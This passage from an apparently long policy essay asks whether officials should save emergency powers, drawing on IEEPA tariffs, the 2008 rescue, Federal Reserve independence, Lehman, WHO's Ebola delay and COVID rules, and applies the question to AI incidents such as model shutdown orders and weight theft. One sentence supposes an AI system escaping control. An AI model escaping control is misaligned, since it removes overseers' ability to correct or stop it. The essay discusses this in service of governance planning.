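Courts may be less willing to infer that an unused power doesn't exist if officials never had occasion to use it. Presidents had many chances to impose tariffs under IEEPA and chose other statutes each time, for products from car tyres to washing machines. But no President in the 1980s could have ordered a developer to shut off an advanced AI model, because there were none. The longer officials face AI incidents without using a power, the less convincing it will be to say they had no occasion to use it.

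A small early use of a power gives limited legal protection to later uses. The government cited President Nixon's 1971 surcharge on imports, which was 10 per cent and lasted less than five months. An appeals court had upheld it in 1975 under the statute that preceded IEEPA. The Supreme Court refused to treat one expressly limited ruling from a specialised court as support for tariffs of any size and length. Presidents' regular use of IEEPA for sanctions did not help the government either. An official who wants to suspend a model in a graver crisis would get more legal support from an earlier, brief suspension than from years of using the same statute to block bank accounts. Even the earlier suspension would not clearly support an indefinite shutdown.

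### What remains of IEEPA for AI

The ruling removed the power to raise revenue under IEEPA and left the statute's other powers in place. The Court declined to set out the full limits of the power to regulate imports, but it gave examples of established uses, including bans on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and on dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process.

An order forbidding American companies to sell a named foreign group access to their models or computing would closely resemble those bans, though it would still have to meet IEEPA's other conditions and survive any dispute over informational materials. An order to stop an American developer from serving American customers would be much further from past practice and would often lack the foreign interest that the statute requires.

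The decision also makes the remaining powers less flexible. Suppose an official wanted to discourage foreign use of American computing during an incident, without cutting it off, by charging foreign customers a fee. A court would probably reject the fee under IEEPA because it would raise revenue, even though the President might lawfully prohibit the same transactions. The government had argued that a power to prohibit imports should include the milder power to tax them, but the Court answered that tariffs differ in kind from the other powers in the statute.

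### When another official uses the power first

No President imposed tariffs under IEEPA from 1977 until 2025. Presidents before then may have preferred other statutes, but if one of them had been saving the power for a severe emergency, his restraint would have achieved nothing. A successor used it on an enormous scale and lost it for all later Presidents, including any who might want only a small, temporary tariff.

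One agency's loss in court can also hurt another. Roberts supported his argument with three earlier rulings against measures that officials had defended as responses to COVID-19. The measures were the CDC's eviction ban, the federal workplace safety agency's vaccine mandate for 84 million people, and the Education Department's cancellation of $430 billion of student debt. None of these agencies handled trade, but their defeats helped Roberts argue against a President's reading of a different emergency law. A public health agency's defeat could likewise hurt an official who handles AI incidents carefully.

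She should therefore consider how many other people can use her power and how cautious they are likely to be. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that somebody else causes the power to be lost, it has only about a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years, even if her own restraint works perfectly. Restraint is worth more when she alone controls the power and expects the worse crisis to come while she is still in office. It is worth less when a successor with different views will soon take over, or when the power will expire on a fixed date whatever she does, as most of the Defense Production Act may in December.

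### Whether Congress could restore a power in time

The 2008 rescue of American banks shows how fast Congress can move when it is frightened. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, and the Treasury asked for new authority that weekend.

| Date in 2008 | Event | Days after the request |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | The Treasury sends Congress a three-page proposal to buy up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets | 0 |
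| 29 September | The House rejects a revised bill, 205 to 228, and share prices plunge | 9 |
| 1 October | The Senate passes another version, 74 to 25 | 11 |
| 3 October | The House passes it, 263 to 171, and President Bush signs it | 13 |
| 28 October | The Treasury makes its first investments in banks | 38 |

Thirteen days is very fast for a law of that size, and the circumstances were favourable. Congress was in session, the leaders of both parties supported a rescue, and members could see every day from falling markets what harm delay might do. The House still rejected the bill on its first vote. Congress also attached conditions, including a chance to block the second half of the money. A re-granted power may therefore be narrower than the original.

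The same law shows that one crisis can create one power and remove another. On 19 September 2008 the Treasury had used the Exchange Stabilization Fund, the source of the Mexican loans, to guarantee investors' holdings in money market funds. In the rescue law, Congress prohibited any future guarantee of that kind. It lifted the prohibition temporarily on 27 March 2020, when COVID-19 had again put those funds under strain, but the Federal Reserve had announced its own programme to support them nine days earlier. Congress did restore the power, but too late for the Treasury to have used it during the worst of the run.

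Some AI incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, would be over long before day thirteen. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can copy in about four and a half hours. After that, a new power over the developer could come too late, as it might if a system had escaped control. Even with New York's 72-hour reporting limit, Congress might not learn that it needed to act until long after the copying had finished.

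Other incidents would leave officials more time. If criminals spent months using a model to defraud people or break into hospital networks, an official who had lost her emergency authority could ask Congress for a replacement and still prevent much of the damage, though victims would suffer during the two-week wait. Officials therefore have more reason to hold a power in reserve if it can stop a theft or an escape in its first hours than if they would use it against a long campaign of misuse.

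An official may also be able to fall back on another statute. In the tariff case, Kavanaugh suggested that the President could reimpose most or all of the tariffs under other laws. The majority replied that those laws carry conditions, such as prior investigations and limits on a tariff's size or duration. If Commerce lost the power to issue is-informed letters, it might still be able to restrict a model's export through an ordinary published rule. A rule could be an adequate substitute in a dispute lasting months, but it would lack the speed that makes the letters useful in an emergency.

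## What central bankers have said about saving their tools

Central bankers have publicly discussed, in unusual detail, how to hold on to powers they may need later. They make two arguments that listeners often confuse. The argument from *standing* is that a central bank may lose its independence if it strays beyond its legal job or keeps emergency tools after the emergency. The argument from *ammunition* is about whether to save interest rate cuts when rates are already close to zero and few cuts remain. The two arguments lead to different advice, and only the first is about others taking a power away.

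### Standing

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, sets interest rates without asking the President or Congress. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a President can fire them only for cause. The usual reason for this protection is that stopping inflation requires high interest rates, which voters dislike, so politicians facing an election would be tempted to delay raising them.

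Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed until 2026, thought the Fed had to keep earning its independence. In *Panel on "Central Bank Independence and the Mandate"*, Powell (2023) said it should use its tools for the goals Congress had assigned, stable prices and maximum employment, and explain its decisions openly. Taking on other goals without a clear mandate, however worthy, would undermine the case for independence. On climate change, he said the Fed could check that banks managed their financial risks from a changing climate, but it would not use interest rates or bank supervision to promote a greener economy, because that was a job for elected politicians.

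During the first weeks of COVID-19, the Fed was lending to businesses, states and cities under a law that allows such loans only in "unusual and exigent circumstances" and with the Treasury's consent. In *Covid-19 and the economy*, Powell (2020) promised to use these powers "forcefully, proactively, and aggressively" until recovery was secure, and then to "put these emergency tools away". He also stressed that the Fed could lend only to solvent borrowers who were likely to repay, and that grants of public money had to come from Congress.

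Powell therefore wanted officials to stay within the purpose of an emergency power, use it forcefully, and give it up promptly. He was not recommending that they use less of it during an emergency.

Later events only partly test his advice. Steven Mnuchin, the Treasury secretary, made the Fed close several of the lending programmes at the end of 2020, although the Fed had publicly said it would prefer to keep them. That December, Congress, which had funded the programmes only nine months earlier, also barred the Treasury from backing copies of most of them without congressional approval. Because the Treasury forced the closures, we don't know whether Congress would have trusted the Fed more if the Fed had given up the tools voluntarily.

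Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor during the 2008 crash who succeeded Powell as chair in 2026, thinks the Fed should have stopped using its emergency tools once the previous crisis ended. *Commanding Heights* (Warsh 2025), a lecture he gave before his appointment, focuses on *quantitative easing*, in which a central bank buys large amounts of government debt and other assets to push down long-term interest rates. The Fed began these purchases when its short-term rate was near zero. Warsh supported them then and says he still does. He objected to a second round in 2010, when in his view the economy was growing strongly and the financial system was stable, and he resigned soon after the Fed announced it.

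His main complaint is that the purchases drew the Fed into budget politics by making government borrowing cheaper, which made it easier for Congress to spend. He also thinks each intervention adds to debt and leaves the economy less able to adjust by itself, so the Fed has to act more aggressively when the next shock comes. By 2025 its holdings were about $7 trillion, nearly ten times what they had been when he joined.

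Warsh also criticised the Fed's work on climate change. The Fed joined an international network of central banks on greening the financial system in late 2020 and left in January 2025. He argued that success at controlling inflation had protected the Fed from critics of its wider activities, and that it lost this protection when prices surged after the pandemic. He concluded that the Fed's independence is "chiefly up to the Fed".

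Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, made a similar case the same spring in an essay for The International Economy (2025). He called the Fed's approach "gain-of-function" monetary policy, after laboratory experiments that give a virus new abilities, and argued that the Fed was threatening its own independence by overusing unusual tools and expanding its mission. Bloomberg's *Bessent Wants Independent Fed Review, Including Monetary Policy* (2025) reports that he repeated the argument in September and called for an outside review of the whole Fed.

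A columnist in Newsday complained that Bessent had made the Fed a scapegoat for problems ranging from inequality and bank failures to overspending by elected politicians. The historian Adam Tooze thought Warsh's wish to narrow the Fed's role had less to do with the standard case for central bank independence than with a campaign on the American right to shrink the administrative state. Someone who wants to shrink the administrative state might still be right that an institution loses support when it overreaches. But an official should be careful about assuming that she can keep her powers by meeting his demands, because he may then demand more.

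### The attempt to remove a governor

Since 2025 the Fed's independence has faced a more direct challenge. In August 2025 President Trump tried to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed. She denies it and says he wants to force the Fed to cut interest rates, as he has repeatedly demanded. In January 2026 his administration also opened a criminal investigation of Powell, which it later dropped. The Korea Herald's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook* notes that no earlier president had tried to oust a governor since the Fed's founding in 1913.

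The Supreme Court ruled five to four in June 2026 that Cook could stay in office while her case continued. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Presidents cannot fire Fed governors at will, and that Trump had not given Cook a proper chance to answer the charges. On the same day, the Court overturned a 1935 precedent, ruling six to three that a President can fire the heads of other agencies previously considered independent.

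The administration then set up a three-member committee to consider whether it has cause to remove Lisa Cook. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of the committee's closed hearing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), Cook's lawyers said on 17 November that she would not attend and called the outcome predetermined.

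So far the Fed has kept its main power and used it against the President's wishes. *Supreme Court Rules Trump Cannot Remove Lisa Cook From Fed* (Coen, 2026) reports that its rate-setting committee voted unanimously to leave rates between 3.5 and 3.75 per cent at Warsh's first meeting as chair. But the Columbia law professor Kathryn Judge, quoted in AP's *What the Supreme Court’s ruling in the Cook case means* (2026), thinks the Fed is more exposed now that it is the only body of its kind left in Washington.

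These events fit Warsh's theory poorly. The President has pressed for lower interest rates, and setting rates is the core of the Fed's legal mandate. If overreach were the main cause of the attack, we would expect him to complain about bond purchases or climate policy instead. A Fed that had fully followed Powell's advice would have faced the same demand for lower rates. Warsh could reply that a central bank with a better record on inflation would have had more defenders, and one case cannot show whether that is true.

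Good behaviour also seems to have made little difference in court. Roberts relied on the Fed's place in a tradition of central banks dating to the country's founding, and on the terms Congress had given its governors. The other agencies lost their protection together, whether they had used their powers cautiously or boldly. An official with an AI power usually works under the President already and has no such independence to lose. She can still learn from the Fed's experience that staying within the statute's purpose and returning a power promptly may satisfy lawmakers who object to overreach, but will not satisfy a politician who wants her to use the power differently.

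### Ammunition

A central bank fights a recession by cutting its short-term interest rate, which makes borrowing cheaper and encourages people and firms to spend. The rate cannot fall far below zero, because savers can hold cash instead, which earns zero interest. Economists call this limit the *zero lower bound*.

The bound is dangerous because spending depends on the real interest rate, which is the stated rate minus inflation. Suppose the central bank's rate is zero and inflation falls from 1 per cent to minus 1 per cent. The real rate then rises from minus 1 to plus 1 per cent, just when a lower rate would help the economy. Spending weakens, prices fall further and the real rate rises again. In a severe case, the spiral continues until something else stops it, such as a large increase in government spending.

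A rate cut, unlike ammunition, keeps working after it is used, so a central bank gains no extra stimulus by saving its last few cuts until a slump is clearly serious. Suppose two central banks have rates of 2 per cent in July. One cuts to zero at once, and the other waits until December to do the same. In December neither can go lower, but the bank that waited has given up five months of cheaper borrowing. Waiting gave it time to learn whether the economy needed help, but the first bank could have raised its rate again if the danger had passed.

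David Reifschneider and John Williams, then economists at the Fed, tested related ideas on the Fed's main computer model of the American economy. Reifschneider and Williams (1999), in *Three Lessons for Monetary Policy in a Low Inflation Era*, a working paper published in a journal the following year, generated 12,000 quarters of artificial history at a time, with random shocks based on those of 1966 to 1995. They began with the *Taylor rule*, a standard formula for setting the interest rate:

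i = R + π + 0.5 × (π − T) + 0.5 × y

Here i is the central bank's rate, π is inflation over the past year, and T is the bank's inflation target. R is the real rate that keeps the economy at its normal level, which they put at 2.5 per cent. The *output gap*, y, is the percentage by which output is above or below that level. If inflation is at a target of 2 per cent and there is no output gap, the rule gives a rate of 4.5 per cent. If inflation falls to 1 per cent and output drops 8 per cent below normal, it gives minus 1 per cent. The bank can only cut to zero, so its rate is one percentage point higher than the rule's.

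Their adjusted rule keeps count of such shortfalls and makes up for them later:

i = max(S − αZ, 0)

S is the rate under the ordinary Taylor rule. Z is the running total of past gaps between the actual rate and S, so it grows while the bank is stuck at zero. α is a number greater than 0 and at most 1 that determines how quickly the bank makes up for those gaps. The "max" means the bank sets the rate at zero whenever the formula gives a negative rate.

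The invented figures below show how this works when α is 1. For simplicity, they leave out the effect of the bank's decisions on the economy.

| Quarter | Taylor rule (S) | Backlog at start (Z) | Ordinary rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

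In the second and third quarters, the bank's rate is too high by a total of 1.5 points. Under the adjusted rule, the bank makes up those 1.5 points by keeping its rate at zero for two more quarters, and then returns to normal.

A central bank's promise of low rates next year helps during the slump because the interest on a five-year loan depends on what lenders expect short-term rates to be over those five years. If lenders believe the central bank will hold its rate down during the recovery, long-term borrowing becomes cheaper today, even though the short-term rate cannot fall further.

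Reifschneider and Williams also tried a more forceful rule, which Dale Henderson and Warwick McKibbin proposed in 1993. It doubles the weight on inflation's distance from target and quadruples the weight on the output gap, so the bank cuts interest rates much further in a slump. The table compares the three rules. Output variability is the standard deviation of the output gap, so a lower figure means a steadier economy.

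| Rule | Time at zero, 0% inflation target | Output variability, 0% target | Time at zero, 2% target | Output variability, 2% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor rule | 14% | 3.6 | 5% | 3.0 |
| Adjusted Taylor rule | 19% | 3.0 | 4% | 2.9 |
| Henderson–McKibbin rule | 31% | 2.4 | 17% | 1.9 |

The most forceful rule most often left the central bank unable to cut interest rates further, but it also produced the steadiest economy. With a zero inflation target, rates were at zero more than twice as much of the time under this rule as under the Taylor rule, yet output varied by a third less. Larger responses kept many downturns from becoming deep. Of the three rules, the one that left the most room to cut performed worst, so the bank would have chosen badly if it had used remaining room as its measure of success.

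There is less evidence for cutting sooner. The adjusted formula changes what the bank does after its interest rate reaches zero. Reifschneider and Williams also drew a path where the bank cuts before that point, and on it the interest rate on two-year bonds fell to zero a year earlier. They did not run the full simulations on this version, because the formula had already removed nearly all the harm from the zero bound.

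They also assumed that the public fully believed the bank's promises and expected a government spending package to end any extremely long slump. Their estimate of R now looks high, since by 2019 Williams put it at about half a per cent. With a 2 per cent inflation target, that makes the normal interest rate 2.5 per cent, the same as in their simulations with a zero target. The zero-target columns, where the bound does the most damage, are therefore the better guide to recent conditions.

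### The debate in 2019

Williams applied these findings to a current policy debate in July 2019, when he was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The economy was growing and unemployment was low, but business investment was weak and growth abroad was slowing. In *Living life near the ZLB*, Williams (2019) advised central bankers with little room to cut interest rates: "don't keep your powder dry". He compared an early cut to a vaccination, which causes a small pain now but prevents a worse illness. He said officials can wait for clearer information when rates are high, but when rates are near zero they should cut at the first sign of trouble and then keep rates low for longer.

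Richard Clarida, the Fed's vice chair, made a similar point in an interview that week. He said the Fed did not need to wait until things got so bad that it had to make a dramatic series of rate cuts (Axios, *Fed wants to "vaccinate the economy" with rate cuts*, 2019).

Investors thought Williams was endorsing a half-point cut at the next meeting, and the New York Fed had to explain that his speech was theoretical, according to Robb (2019), in *Fed’s wisest strategy is to cut interest rates at first sign*. The confusion illustrates a drawback of acting early, which is that people may read an early move, or even talk of one, as a sign that officials know of an undisclosed danger. An early order against an AI developer could cause similar alarm, particularly if the government keeps its evidence secret.

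The Fed cut interest rates by a quarter of a point at the end of the month. Two of its regional presidents, Esther George and Eric Rosengren, voted against the cut because they thought the economy was too strong to need it. Officials who doubt that a tool is needed vote the same way as officials who want to keep it in reserve, so a vote against using a tool is weak evidence that the voter wanted to save it.

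### Why the result does not settle the matter for emergency powers

The case against saving rate cuts depends on the zero lower bound staying where it is, however often the bank cuts. An emergency power over AI may be different, because Congress could take it away after an official uses it early. The two central banks in the example had the same rate in December whichever month they cut, but an official who loses her power after the first incident is worse off in the second than one who kept it.

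A central bank can also reverse its decisions more easily. If a rate cut proves unnecessary, the bank can raise its rate at the next meeting, and borrowers will have had a few weeks of lower rates. An official can lift an order against a developer just as quickly, but the customers who moved to a competitor may not return, and the lawsuit may continue. Presidents and borrowers generally welcome rate cuts, whereas an order to shut off a popular model harms groups that are organised to oppose it.

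The result carries over to AI only for incidents that grow. Early interest rate cuts help because they make a deep slump less likely. Similarly, an order that stops criminals from using a model may prevent the larger attack they would have built up to, and an order that secures a model's weights prevents every later misuse of a stolen copy. Here the graver crisis is a later stage of the early incident, so saving the power means letting the crisis develop. If the graver crisis would have a separate cause, such as a different developer's system two years later, stopping today's incident does little to prevent it. The official then has to weigh the present harm against the risk of losing the power, and the research on interest rates doesn't address that choice.

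### Lehman Brothers

The most disputed decision to hold back in modern central banking came in September 2008. Six months earlier, the Fed had lent nearly $30 billion to get JPMorgan Chase to take over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. Paul Volcker, a former Fed chair who usually supported the Fed strongly, said it had gone "to the very edge of its lawful and implied power". Warsh recalls that he and his colleagues took this as a warning. Many politicians were angrier. On 7 September the government also took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies.

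Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank than Bear Stearns, began to run out of cash that week as lenders refused to renew its loans. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, told the heads of the big Wall Street firms that the government would not put in money. The British bank Barclays considered buying Lehman, but British regulators would not let it guarantee Lehman's debts without a Barclays shareholder vote. With no buyer and no loan, Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September.

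Within a day, a large money market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer repay its investors in full, and investors in other funds rushed to withdraw their money. On Tuesday the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurance company that had guaranteed huge amounts of mortgage debt, and the government took a stake of almost 80 per cent in return.

Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, and Paulson maintain that they had no legal way to save Lehman. At the time, the Fed could make emergency loans to almost any company, but the Reserve Bank making the loan had to be satisfied with the security for it. They say Lehman did not have enough sound assets to pledge, whereas AIG could offer its profitable insurance businesses. In 2010, Bernanke told the official inquiry into the crisis that saving Lehman would have required breaking the law. If that is correct, Lehman is not an example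 of officials holding back a power for later, because they had none they could use.

The economist Laurence Ball rejected this account in his 2018 book *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*. He reconstructed Lehman's finances and concluded that it had enough collateral for a loan that would have kept it open, with little risk to the taxpayer. He found no sign that officials had examined whether the collateral was adequate before they decided against a loan. He also argued that the loan to AIG was riskier than a loan to Lehman would have been, because the value of AIG's insurance businesses was hard to establish. In Ball's view, Paulson made the decision, although the law gave that power to the Fed. Ball thinks criticism of earlier rescues influenced Paulson, and that Paulson and others underestimated the harm the bankruptcy would do.

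Two other economists, William Cline and Joseph Gagnon, had argued in 2013 that Lehman was deeply insolvent, so a loan would have supported a firm that could not survive. Nobody can be sure what Lehman's property holdings were worth when few people were buying.

On the day Lehman went bankrupt, Paulson said he had never considered it appropriate to risk taxpayers' money on the firm. Bernanke told Congress the following week that investors had had time to prepare for its failure. Neither man cited a lack of legal authority in these statements. In his 2015 memoir, Bernanke explained that they had agreed to be vague because admitting that they could not save Lehman might have started runs on other firms. This is plausible, but it also means that the public record from those days cannot confirm that they lacked the authority to save it.

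Ball makes the stronger case about the law, though perhaps not about Lehman's solvency. The statute let the lender judge whether its collateral was good enough, and the Fed judged generously two days later when it wanted to save AIG. Ball's account of the motive is less convincing. If fear of criticism did influence Paulson, he would resemble the American officials who refused money to Thailand in 1997, who also seem to have wanted to avoid a fight. But there is little sign that he was deliberately saving the power for a worse crisis.

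If anyone hoped to preserve the Fed's power by letting Lehman fail, it didn't work. The Fed used the same power on a larger scale within two days, and in 2010 Congress barred it from making such loans to rescue individual firms. One refusal among several rescues gave lawmakers little reason to see the Fed as restrained, though the limits might have been harsher if it had saved Lehman too.

Supporters of holding back can point out that the visible disaster of Lehman's bankruptcy helped officials obtain a power they had lacked. Paulson has said that Congress would not have approved the $700 billion rescue fund before the crash became so severe, and he is probably right, since the House voted the plan down even two weeks after Lehman failed. But officials obtained that power only after the panic had spread through the financial system, and they needed it partly because Lehman had failed.

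## What health officials have said about saving their powers

Health officials also worry that acting now will make it harder to act later, but they often fear losing the public's patience or their own credibility rather than a legal power. A mask rule depends on millions of people wearing masks, and an international alarm depends on governments believing it. Officials may therefore hold back even when no legislature or court threatens to limit their authority.

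### The World Health Organization and Ebola

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations' health agency. Its director-general can declare a *public health emergency of international concern* under the International Health Regulations, which bind all WHO members. The declaration is a formal alert, issued with recommendations, that is meant to bring in money and staff from other governments. It does not let WHO close a border or send doctors into a country uninvited.

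WHO first used its power to declare emergencies in April 2009, for a new strain of H1N1 influenza known as swine flu, and declared a pandemic that June. Most people who caught the virus had a mild illness, and several European governments were left with millions of unwanted vaccine doses. In 2010 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of exaggerating the danger, and journalists reported that some of its advisers had done paid work for drug companies. An independent review in 2011 found no wrongdoing. The criticism damaged WHO's credibility, but governments did not reduce its legal power to declare emergencies.

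In March 2014 WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea. The Associated Press later obtained internal messages from the following months and described them in *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*, published by CBS News. In mid-April, after at least 100 deaths in Guinea, a WHO Ebola specialist warned a colleague in Geneva that they were seeing "the tip of an iceberg". On 4 June a WHO scientist told headquarters that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. Sylvie Briand, head of the epidemic diseases department, replied the next day that a declaration would not help control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved. She thought diplomacy might work better for now. On 10 June she and other officials wrote to the director-general, Margaret Chan, that declaring an emergency, or even calling a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as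 a hostile act".

Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, about two months after the proposal. By then countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and nearly 1,000 deaths. The epidemic ended in 2016 with about 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths, so more than 90% of the deaths came after the declaration.

Nobody can say how many of those people an earlier declaration would have saved. After the declaration, Britain and France promised clinics and the United States promised up to 3,000 troops, though President Obama did not announce the American deployment until more than five weeks had passed.

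The officials who hesitated to raise the alarm had sensible fears about travel restrictions. Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's work on Ebola, told the Associated Press that the world had responded to the alarm by trying to restrict travel. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts who reviewed WHO's performance, confirmed that more than 40 countries imposed restrictions that WHO had not recommended. The restrictions hurt the affected economies and made it harder to bring in staff and supplies. But the delay did not spare the three worst-hit countries this harm, and by August they had a much larger epidemic to fight.

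#### Whether the criticism over swine flu caused the delay

The panel listed criticism that WHO had raised the alarm too readily in 2009 among the reasons for its delay over Ebola in 2014. This gives some support to the idea that the criticism made WHO wait too long, but the panel also listed unreliable figures, governments that denied the extent of the outbreak, fear of challenging those governments, worry about their economies, and a belief that Ebola outbreaks stay small. It did not say how much each reason mattered. Two months earlier, the panel had said in an interim report that it was still unclear why the warnings of May to July 2014 had not produced an adequate response, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015).

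The messages that the Associated Press quoted mention offended governments, damaged economies and the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, but not swine flu. Officials might not have put a fear of criticism in writing, and WHO denied that politics had influenced the decision. CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration* reports that a spokeswoman said people had misread the leaked documents.

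WHO had also declared an international emergency over polio in May 2014, a month before Briand advised against one for Ebola. If the criticism over swine flu in 2009 had made WHO unwilling to use the power at all, it probably would not have done that. Polio was an easier case, since governments had been trying to eradicate it together for decades, but the declaration suggests that WHO's reluctance was specific to Ebola. The swine flu criticism may have contributed, but there is much better evidence that WHO held back for fear of angering the countries concerned, and it would have had that fear without the criticism.

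If anyone at WHO held back to protect its standing, the attempt failed. After doing too little about Ebola in 2014, WHO came closer to losing its role than it had after overreacting in 2009. The United Nations set up its own mission to take over the fight against Ebola, and the Associated Press attributed this to WHO's lack of leadership. The panel had to consider giving WHO's emergency work to a new agency or to another part of the UN, but decided against both, partly because a new agency would take one to two years to set up.

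### The British argument about fatigue

On 12 March 2020, the British government told people with a new cough or a fever to stay at home for seven days. Many other European countries had gone further. At a press conference that day, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said Britain was waiting because people start with good intentions but their enthusiasm flags. If the government began too early, they might tire just as the epidemic peaked, when their efforts would matter most.

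Whitty treated the public's patience as something that each day of restrictions used up, which implied that the government should save restrictions for around the peak. No legal powers were at risk, and Parliament passed sweeping new emergency powers within two weeks.

The origin of the idea, which became known as "behavioural fatigue", is still unclear. SPI-B, a committee of behavioural scientists, advised the government on such questions. One of its members, Robert West, said the term had not come from SPI-B and did not exist in the scientific literature, according to The Independent's *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’*. He also thought it grossly oversimplified the subject. More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter that March asking the government to publish its evidence. A witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) links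 the fear of fatigue to a wider habit in government of seeing the public as poor reasoners who cannot be trusted to act sensibly and so need officials to steer them.

People did grow tired of some restrictions. Anna Petherick and colleagues later compared surveys from 14 countries and found that physical distancing declined during 2020 while mask-wearing increased. This suggests that people tire more of burdensome measures, such as a ban on seeing family, than of easy ones like wearing a mask, which can become a habit.

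Even if patience is limited, waiting is a poor way to save it when infections are growing fast. Suppose infections double every three and a half days without restrictions and halve every two weeks with them. If the government waits one week, infections grow fourfold. It then needs two halvings, or four weeks of restrictions, just to return to where it would have started. These figures are only illustrative, but a delay uses up more patience than it saves whenever the hazard grows faster without restrictions than it shrinks under them.

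#### What the Inquiry found

On 16 March 2020 the UK government advised people to avoid social contact, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, published in November 2025, calls the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too late" and concludes that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. Contrary to what the fatigue argument predicted, it adds that the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the advisory measures had come sooner, while there were fewer cases.

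Fear of fatigue was probably only one of several reasons for the delay. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's summary does not mention it and attributes the delay to a lack of information and urgency. Limited testing hid how far the virus had spread. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* quotes a harsher judgement, that incompetence and over-optimism in government led officials to dismiss warnings from China for weeks. BBC News reports that the Inquiry found Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to give up trying to contain the virus. If officials had known the true number of cases, they might have acted sooner despite their worries about the public's patience.

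The Inquiry's best-known figure is that an earlier lockdown would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson gave the Inquiry evidence from a model that put the reduction in deaths at 48 per cent, and the Inquiry calculated the figure from that. In a letter to the Inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Ed Humpherson (2026), who heads Britain's statistics regulator, objected to the statement in its executive summary that modelling had "established" the figure. He wrote that this wording gave readers too little idea of the uncertainty in any such model.

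He had also learned from Ferguson that the Inquiry had misdescribed the model's comparison. In the hypothetical case, both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown of 23 March happened a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the lives saved by starting both sooner, and a lockdown on 16 March without earlier voluntary measures would presumably have saved fewer people.

The Inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), accepted in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that "established" was too definite. He replied that the published paper behind the evidence had not made the comparison clear, and that Hallett had based her conclusion about timing on all the evidence, of which this model was one part. Some critics also reject the conclusion. An article in UnHerd (2025) accused the Inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affected deaths.

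The correction makes the estimate more useful for judging the fatigue argument, because Whitty was explaining a delay to all the stronger measures, including voluntary ones. The estimate still can't show that the public would have kept complying, because a model of this kind shifts people's actual behaviour a week earlier and so assumes the compliance that Whitty doubted. But most restrictions in England lasted until 4 July, about 15 weeks after the lockdown began. For the fatigue argument to hold, compliance would have had to fall sharply in a sixteenth week among people who had already put up with 15.

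Events that autumn also support acting early. The Inquiry found that Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures, saw cases grow more gradually, and avoided a nationwide lockdown. England began with weak restrictions and had to lock down on 5 November. The two countries differ in other ways that may have affected these outcomes. The Inquiry also found that reports of ministers and advisers breaking the rules undermined public confidence. If so, officials may preserve more of the public's patience by following their own rules than by delaying them.

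### Taking masks off so that they could go back on

In February 2022 the United States was coming out of its largest wave of COVID-19 infections. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised Americans on when to wear masks. Its director, Rochelle Walensky, said at a briefing on 16 February that the CDC wanted to give people a break from masks when conditions improved and then "have the ability to reach for them again should things worsen" (White House, 2022). Cases had fallen by about 40 per cent in a week, but about 2,200 people were still dying each day.

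She repeated the point on 25 February, when the agency announced new guidance. It had previously based its advice on how widely the virus was spreading. By that measure, more than 97 per cent of counties still had substantial or high transmission in mid-February. It now gave more weight to hospital admissions and available beds, and recommended indoor masks for everyone only in counties where the combined measure was high. About 70 per cent of Americans lived in counties below that level, according to the CDC transcript of the announcement. In March, Walensky advised people to put their masks in a drawer and expect that they might need them again, Deseret News reported.

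Her statement may have described a plan to give people a break from masks so that they would be willing to wear them again later, or it may have meant only that rules should follow conditions. Ashish Jha, a public health expert advising the White House, compared masks to a raincoat, which people wear in the rain and take off afterwards, according to a radio transcript from WMKY (2022). His comparison fits the second reading, since people take off a raincoat because the rain has stopped, not to save it for a worse storm. Several Democratic governors had already announced an end to their own mask rules, so the CDC might have lost influence by waiting longer, whether or not it believed a break would preserve the public's patience.

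Philadelphia brought back its indoor mask rule on 18 April 2022, as cases rose, and became the first large American city to do so. It was following its own warning system, which was stricter than the CDC's. Local businesses and residents had already sued. The city dropped the rule four days later, saying that hospital admissions were falling and cases were levelling off. Alameda County in California, which includes Oakland, restored its rule in early June and kept it for about three weeks.

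Los Angeles County came closer to testing the new guidance. In mid-July it reached the CDC's high level, and its health director, Barbara Ferrer, said the indoor rule would return on 29 July if the county stayed there for two weeks. Beverly Hills and several other cities said they would not enforce it. On 28 July Ferrer announced that cases and hospital admissions were falling and that the county would not bring back the rule.

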